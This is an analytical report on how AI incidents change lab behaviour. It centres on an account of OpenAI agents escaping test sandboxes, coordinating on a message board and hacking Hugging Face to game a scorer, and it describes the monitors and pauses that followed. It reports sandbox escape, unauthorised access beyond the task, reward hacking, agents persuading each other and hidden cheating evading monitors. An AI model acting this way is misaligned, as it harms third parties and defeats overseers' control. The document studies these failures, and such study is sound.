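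When companies did respond, the law and the identity of the victim seemed to affect what they did. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved a company's own system harming its users. In three, the authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. Most of the other four led to little more than a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people on Twitter in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They compared small groups of cases without a statistical model, so they cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the harm.

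The database is also a biased sample. It depends on English-language news and a few very active editors, so it favours surprising and controversial events. It leaves out failures that a company found and fixed quietly, which makes companies look worse than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody outside the company noticed, which makes companies look better.

### Publicity, lawsuits or severity

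Companies did not consistently respond faster to more severe incidents. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users within days, when the known damage was mostly embarrassment, while the theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican records led to no comparable change. Severe harm can still lead to changes later, since the strongest protections for minors came after deaths.

Publicity is a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because the Chinese hacking campaign made front pages and changed little. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that presentation matters, and that people notice an incident when a lab says it is important. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a closed test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. The disclosure attracted little attention. But the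 hacking campaign was announced prominently, so presentation cannot be the whole explanation either.

Companies responded fastest when their own customers complained. Customer pressure can work against safety as well as for it. OpenAI took about three days to start withdrawing the flattering update, and less than a day to bring back GPT-4o, which was also too flattering.

Companies that faced lawsuits made slower and more expensive changes, such as age prediction at OpenAI and the end of open-ended chat for minors at Character.AI. It is unclear how much the lawsuits alone contributed, because each case followed a death and brought press coverage and political attention. How much a company has to give up also seems to matter a great deal. Microsoft's limit affected few conversations and OpenAI had an older version ready to restore, so both could act quickly without giving up much.

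Most near misses inside a lab will have no victim who can sue and no customers who complain. The blackmail finding had neither, but Anthropic still published it, studied it and worked to correct it. Evidently, a lab that is already worried can do these things without outside pressure. However, Anthropic did not hold back Claude Opus 4 while it looked for the cause.

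## The Hugging Face incident and what the labs changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed computing environments and together broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot". Unlike the companies behind the earlier chatbot failures, it then stopped some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. The breach is therefore the best evidence so far on whether a serious failure makes a lab more careful. It also provides evidence on whether smaller near misses do, because OpenAI staff had noticed similar behavior by agents three times in the previous seven weeks.

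### Three warnings before the attack

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team saw both happen |
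| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the shared service | After an alarm, the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service | Staff discovered the takeover, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing |
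| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | After another alarm, staff stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI made its role public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

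### Why the warnings taught OpenAI so little

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in late May knew about the board, as did the staff on call on 27 June, but this most important piece of information did not reach the leaders.

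Those leaders treated the outage as a security fault. They asked how the intruder had got in, closed that route and restored the service. But the intruder was a model that OpenAI was training, and this response, sensible against a human, did not change the habits the model had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could message each other, and had sometimes unknowingly rewarded it for cheating with other agents' help. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but agents made another within two days of the repair.

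It is harder to explain why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June, since they had a serious alarm and a largely correct account of its cause. They may have let it continue because hacking does not look very alarming during a hacking test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning would be most useful here, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the staff misjudged the danger or lacked the authority to stop the test.

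The failure resembles what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA, where the way the agency was organised hid how serious a known problem was. But NASA's managers knew about the falling foam for almost 22 years and came to accept it. At OpenAI only about six weeks passed between the sighting in May and the attack, and the leaders may never have had the facts they needed. If so, the company's main failure was not getting bad news to its leaders, which is probably easier to correct than a settled habit of tolerating it. This interpretation relies on OpenAI's own account of its conduct, because the outside investigators studied only the agents.

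OpenAI accepts some blame. It said in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, read this as an admission that the attack was avoidable. That seems right, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI had resumed only days earlier, and keeping those tests off would have prevented this particular attack.

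### What the investigators found

METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

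Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was spreading quickly joined in. That figure probably overstates how readily an ordinary agent would join, since agents usually found the board after getting stuck on an impossible task and looking for a way to cheat. Still, most of those that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group.

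The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and persuaded them to try risky experiments. An agent that agreed would probably fail its own task, but the others would learn something about the scorer.

OpenAI's analysis helps explain what set this off. None of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already used a method that amounted to cheating to find the answer the scorer required. They kept going because they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not improve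 their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. Then a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission. So the model recognised some of the limits on its task, but other agents could easily persuade it to ignore them.

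The incident was severe enough to surprise Cotra, who doubted that people would get another warning as clear. It was new for hundreds of agents to spend days pursuing an aim nobody had given them. The harm to Hugging Face does not by itself explain her judgement, since human hackers routinely do worse. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

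### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI (2026) initially described the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised tighter controls on its test systems. It has since acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The company had made the same mistake about the outage in early July, but this time it changed its mind after investigating for weeks and bringing in outsiders.

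OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking the hacking test and cutting its research environments off from the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the prototype mainly responsible. It also paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the larger changes on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The July agents had learned many of their bad habits in this stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

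OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools. The monitors check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the hacking tests. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

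For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. Their alarm was real, so if it had counted as severe enough, under the new rule they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the attack. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

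The time limits look short enough for an incident like the one in July. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so people should reach a decision in about an hour. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI also says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and a detector usually does well on a case its designers have just studied.

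The measures were expensive by the standards of earlier responses to AI failures. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and moved staff to security and safety work. But the pause covered only one stage of training for one group of models. ChatGPT kept running, and OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the breach.

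OpenAI also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The existing version focused more on what a model could do if someone misused it than on what a model might do by itself during training.

### Separating the breach from Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) linked the August measures to the breach. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that they were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the breach. Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was also getting better at hacking, which gave the company another reason to act.

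On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of such a model since April 2025, even if the company did not plan to release it. If OpenAI followed this policy, it would have had to slow work on Astra even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

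The order of events partly separates the two influences. OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted its research systems in July, before the Astra announcement. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) also dates the first halt in development to July, after the breach became public. The dates are not conclusive, because OpenAI may have seen early results from Astra by then, but they suggest that the breach alone was enough to cause a pause.

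The monitoring requirement starts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is weaker than Astra and was already available to the public. Sol's part in the attack can explain why OpenAI began to monitor tests of this weaker model, whereas Astra's abilities cannot. OpenAI says it added a further rule, which requires monitoring of all uses of Astra with tools, because of the finding on 7 August.

No such test works for the largest training run, because OpenAI gave both reasons for keeping it on hold, and a company worried about either one might have done the same.

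The two reasons were also connected. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face, and as far as anyone knows that is true. But according to the technical report, a different model from the same family took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face also came close to the definition of Critical, because the agents had found new ways through a real company's defences though nobody had given them that goal. OpenAI may have been more willing to apply the Critical label to Astra because it had just seen what a similar ability could lead to.

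The breach probably led to the first pause, the wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule, while the framework probably led to most of the restrictions on Astra. The framework's effect matters as much as the breach's in judging whether near misses are necessary to make labs cautious. OpenAI had written the rule about Critical models more than a year earlier, without an incident forcing it to, and the rule still seems to have slowed the company down.

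### From September to December

On 20 September an agent in a search exercise bypassed the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, by the Chinese journalist 吴 (2026), reported that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, staff began a review three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alarm led OpenAI to them. The new monitoring worked much better on its first publicly known test, although the run lasted well beyond the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, so that limit may not have applied.

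OpenAI decided not to restart the run. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's training already penalised this sort of escape, but the agent had escaped anyway. OpenAI planned to begin again with more measures to keep the model to its task.

In July OpenAI had mentioned only a handful of misused accounts beyond Hugging Face. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, a review of past activity had led the company to notify dozens of third parties. Some agents had got past access controls, and others had posted material that website owners had to clean up. On 25 September OpenAI said that agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, although they had apparently obtained only public information.

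Within a day, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again. Condon quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and its expectation that it would have to pause again. OpenAI stopped work even though the escape had done no known harm and its own monitors had caught it. At NASA, by contrast, each flight that survived its damage made the next one easier to approve. But OpenAI was also under pressure from politicians and the press by then, so it is hard to say how it would have responded to the same event in private.

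A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that its unauthorised behaviour worried OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". The decision kept a promise OpenAI had made after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, which was to let behaviour problems block a launch.

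OpenAI's decision to shelve a better product shortly before its release is the strongest evidence that the company became more cautious, because it meant giving up revenue and letting competitors catch up. The new safeguards are less convincing, because the breach had made OpenAI look careless and given it a good reason to announce them whether or not it intended to give up much for them. The model's own test results were the immediate reason for shelving it, so the breach doesn't fully explain the decision. But a lab that had not just been through such a summer might have found those results easier to excuse.

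On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack these environments by trying to escape from hardened machines, find new routes to the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI also described how it was resuming training of its most advanced models with stronger defences. It is not publicly clear whether the largest run, which has been on hold since August, was among those that resumed.

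OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said the same month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In the four months after the breach, it had released two major models and shelved one, a slower pace than it had planned.

### Which measures address the causes

OpenAI's measures range from narrow fixes to attempts to remove the causes of the incident. The incident happened because the models had learned to cheat and the company was slow to react when they did.

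| Measure | Effect on the models' behaviour | Effect on the company's slow reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the weaknesses that agents had used | None; blocks known routes only | None |
| Offline and better isolated environments | None, but limits the harm | Gives staff more time |
| Required monitoring | None, unless OpenAI trains on the results | Shows staff the problem sooner |
| 30-minute rule and clearer authority to stop a run | None | Makes stopping the normal choice |
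| Rewards for stopping when a task is broken | Aims to remove a motive for cheating | None |
| Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Aims to stop agents from recruiting each other | None |
| Pauses and the hold | None directly | Gives staff time to work on both |

Closing the known weaknesses was the clearest narrow fix, and the events of early July show how little it can achieve. Better isolation is a broader fix, because it should also stop escapes by routes nobody has discovered yet. But a model trying to escape will keep looking for a way out, and each new model will be better at finding one.

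The changes to monitoring and incident response are the most convincing because they address what went wrong between May and July, when people noticed the agents' behaviour but nobody with the authority to stop it understood what it meant. The September escape gives some evidence that these changes work.

It is less certain that OpenAI has changed what its models are inclined to do. It found four patterns behind the attack: cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals. Its new training addresses all four and goes well beyond a filter. For example, an agent can now earn a reward for reporting that a task is broken, which should reduce the incentive to cheat. But the agent that escaped in September did so despite penalties for escaping, and OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra too unreliable to release, so the new training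 had not solved the problem by the end of that month.

This training is also in tension with what OpenAI wants from its products. The company had trained the July prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and customers pay for both qualities. Teaching a model to give up on impossible tasks but not hard ones is difficult, since nobody may know beforehand which tasks are impossible.

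Penalising cheating also risks teaching a model to hide it instead of giving it up, as Carlsmith described. OpenAI's monitors can recognise plans to cheat because the July agents wrote theirs down so openly. If later models stop writing their plans down, a lower rate of detected cheating will be weak evidence that they cheat less.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI misjudges the whole problem by treating the incident as "mostly prosaic", something better engineering can prevent. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI describes at length how its training went wrong. But in the same technical report it calls the incident an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description was already hard to reconcile with the sightings in May and June, and by late September OpenAI was notifying dozens of third parties about its agents' behaviour. If the July attack was unusual,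 it was mainly because the agents got so far.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the systems around it during the hacking exercise. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. This supports Heidy Khlaaf's view that basic precautions would have prevented much of the damage. But a hundredfold reduction still leaves a lab exposed if it runs tens of thousands of agents and some of them can persuade others to join in.

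### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The breach at OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own test runs, where it found three intrusions, or about one in 47,000 runs. These models could reach the internet only when someone had set up the test wrongly, so the low rate does not show how often a model would attack a real company if it had the chance.

According to 北京商报, the models involved included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and one of their actions was to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so these failures might have stayed unknown if OpenAI's had not become public. One lab's near miss can make another more careful in this way without persuading anyone of a new theory of AI risk, since Anthropic only had to wonder whether the same thing had happened to it.

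The newspaper also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, stopped changes to some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. These steps resemble OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no Astra-like announcement at the time that could explain them. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have acted on the breach alone. But Anthropic has always presented itself as unusually worried about AI, so its response is weak evidence of what a less worried company would do. Moving engineers to security work also helps a lab find the causes of an incident but does not by itself fix them.

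Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in public files in the other two. Irregular, which tests AI models for the labs, ran the tests for both Meta and Google. It attributed Meta's incident to the same faulty setup that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. These failures are therefore not fully independent evidence about how models behave, and a better test environment would have prevented at least some of them. But the models came from different companies, and each broke into a real system once it had the opportunity.

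Far more is publicly known about what OpenAI and Anthropic changed than about what Google and Meta did. Google disclosed the hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The hacks took place in the same month that a team at OpenAI first saw its agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. If Google knew about the hacks at the time and had told other labs, OpenAI would have had a better reason to take what its team saw seriously.

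## Why a convinced lab may still not slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. That same month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

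The leaders of a lab can sincerely believe both that everyone is going too fast and that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. Another near miss might then strengthen the first belief without changing what they do.

### A race in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its extreme. In his model, two rivals race to deploy AGI. He has the United States and China in mind, but the same logic could apply to two labs. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. What each of them gets depends on five quantities:

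- V is the economic value of a safe AGI.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.
- π is the chance that the system turns out to be safe.
- D is what a disaster would cost each rival.

A disaster harms both rivals, whichever of them caused it. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

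Each rival would rather lead than follow if the payoff from leading is larger than the payoff from following. Both payoffs include the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Leading is better once V exceeds the threshold V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D.

Tan compares this with the value above which deploying is worthwhile in itself, meaning that the leader's payoff is positive. That threshold is V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), and it does rise with D. Suppose deployment costs 10 (I = 10), the winner takes everything (S = 0) and the system has an 80% chance of being safe (π = 0.8).

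| Cost of a disaster to each rival (D) | Value at which rivals deploy (V_P) | Value at which deploying is worthwhile (V_S) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If AGI is worth 20 and a disaster means a loss of 100, a rival that deploys can expect to lose 14, while one that lets the other deploy can expect to lose 20. So both try to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the expected losses rise to 194 and 200, but deploying first is still better by 6.

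In a nuclear standoff, a country that decides not to attack will usually survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In Tan's race, holding back doesn't protect a lab, because a disaster caused by its rival would harm everyone.

The result gets worse if each rival thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the other's 70%, and a disaster means a loss of 50. Each then believes that going first cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 5. The threshold falls from 12.5 to (10 − 5) / 0.8, or 6.25. The size of the disaster now matters, and a larger one makes each rival more willing to deploy. If the loss is 100, the threshold falls to zero, and each rival would deploy a worthless system just to stop the other from deploying.

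Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman. All three have justified competing partly by saying that a responsible developer needs to be at the front, though at most one of them can be the safest.

Tan concludes that warning shots will not slow the race, and may speed it up if each side trusts itself more than its rival. He makes one exception, for a warning severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

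### What else a warning can change

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes that a warning changes only the rivals' estimate of D. A lab also learns from a real incident how reliable its own safeguards are. If a warning halves a lab's confidence that its system is safe, from 80% to 40%, V_P doubles from 12.5 to 25. If the value of AGI doubled every year, this would delay deployment by a year.

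The delay would not make the eventual decision wiser. With D at 100, the same loss of confidence raises V_S from 37.5 to 175, so the suicide region becomes six times as wide. But a year is useful if the labs spend it on safety research. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research produces results. If a lab discovers that its chance is 40% instead of 80% because the research is slower than it thought, it needs about three times as much research time in total to reach 80%.

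The effect of a warning also depends on whose system it discredits. If one lab's accident lowers a competitor's estimate of the chance that the lab's system is safe from 70% to 60%, while the competitor still gives its own system an 80% chance, the competitor's threshold falls from 6.25 to zero with D at 50. If the accident instead convinces both labs that each system has only a 60% chance of being safe, the threshold rises to 16.7. Anthropic's response to the July breach was closer to the second case, because it searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real companies. A lab that blamed the breach on OpenAI's carelessness could have taken it as a reason to hurry.

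Losses that only the failing lab bears do not cancel out. If the leader alone loses 50 when its system proves unsafe, V_P rises to (10 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.8, or 25. Liability law could impose such a loss, but a near miss already brings some, such as lost customers, delayed products and a damaged reputation. The disaster in Tan's model harms everyone, so a lab that would not slow down to avoid it might still slow down to avoid a near miss that hurts only its own business.

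Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful for the models that labs sell today. Several labs earn money from similar models, and OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and release a successor in November. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, V_P again rises to 25, and if the two share it equally, neither gains by going first. The assumption is more plausible for a system that could rapidly improve itself or give its owner a decisive military advantage. So competition may leave labs much less room for caution about the most dangerous systems than about most products.

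### When shared danger makes restraint stable

Tan's rivals also assume that if one of them waits, the other will deploy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, drops this assumption and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

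Mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss, c, is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains on average by accelerating while the other stays careful. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, this gain is 16. The table shows what a country can expect if c is 10 or 30.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
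| Accelerated | Careful | 66 | 46 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If the loss is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would do better if neither did. If the loss is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. A warning that persuaded both countries to raise their estimate from 10 to 30 would therefore make restraint possible.

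It would not guarantee restraint, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too. Accelerating is then better by 16 at either cost, which is Tan's cancellation again. The two models differ mainly in what each side expects of the other. A country unsure of its rival should be careful if c times the chance that the rival is careful exceeds 16. If c is 30, it needs to be at least 53% confident that its rival will be careful, but if c is 100, 16% is enough. The worse the shared danger looks, the less confidence each side needs, though this makes no difference to a side that is certain the other will race.

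Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice countries make before a race begins, while in his model the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but a race already under way can still stop. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can speed up, pause and restart at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects. If it is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

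The firms can restrain themselves because the danger depends on the most advanced system. A leader that pauses stops adding to the danger until its rival catches up, which makes the leader safer. In Tan's model, a player that waits gains no safety. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since a lab that pauses reduces the risk from its own models but can't prevent another lab from building something similar a few months later.

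Restraint is harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI labs hide a good deal of their progress. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model, which had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Until then, a competitor that had agreed to match OpenAI's pace would have judged that pace by a weaker model.

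### How little one lab achieves alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up three AI labs. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three racing labs would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, if a rule held all three labs to the same pace, and they chose the pace that maximised their combined profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

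A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require as a group. The lab counts only its own share of the danger removed, and it gives up some of its chance of winning the largest prize. The group doesn't lose the prize by waiting, because one of its members wins it anyway.

If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Safety work without a limit on speed also achieves less than it seems. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by increasing their research on new abilities from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, which is still far higher than under a common pace. Better safeguards after a near miss could have the same side effect, because a lab that feels safer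 has less reason to wait.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because they change with the model's assumptions. With two labs instead of three, the race takes almost 28 months, and if arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize, it takes 29. But the model suggests that competition can outweigh caution even when it is less absolute than Tan makes it. The labs in Gan's model respond to danger, since each one's speed adds to it, but far too little.

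### When competitors misread a warning

A lab that wants others to slow down has to tell them what it has found, which can make them speed up instead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can warn the world about a dangerous ability only after finding solid evidence of it. A competitor may take that evidence as a sign that the lab is making progress, and bring forward its next investment to catch up. In the model, more advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying labs to report would produce more warnings, but each warning would be more likely to make a competitor speed up.

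Some 2026 warnings fit this description well. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In August, OpenAI said that Astra might be able to attack well-defended targets on its own. Defenders got useful notice from these announcements, and competitors learned what had become possible. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any competitor sped up as a result, since they don't know how fast it would have gone otherwise.

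Competitors may also think a lab is exaggerating the risk. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project. Because each lab fears losing its place in the race, it may set its risk threshold for acting so high that even a compelling warning does not meet it. If a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival learns to distrust it, which makes the problem worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it.

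By that standard the July breach was a good warning. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so nobody could dismiss the attack itself as OpenAI's invention. Other labs could look for similar behaviour in their own records, as Anthropic did. Competitors would find it much harder to confirm a danger that only the most advanced lab's unreleased model can demonstrate.

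### What the labs asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

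The signatories said that competitive pressure would keep a company or country from slowing down by itself. That explanation fits people who, as Abraham and colleagues describe, would hold back if they could be sure that others would too, but it also fits people who want credit for caution without giving anything up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and signing committed nobody to anything. OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence of sincerity, because they were expensive.

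Pachocki (2026) set out the conflict more openly in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Yet he wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He did not think rushing towards this was the right choice for researchers collectively, but he saw it as "the only way to remain at the frontier". His best argument for hurrying was that people will need much smarter models to defend against other dangerous AI systems, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

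Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he did not want to contribute to the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone who believes all this and stays must think the race would be more dangerous without his lab. This is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

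Governments have so far offered the labs little of what they asked for. In June Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 29 September five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact providing for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start". The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

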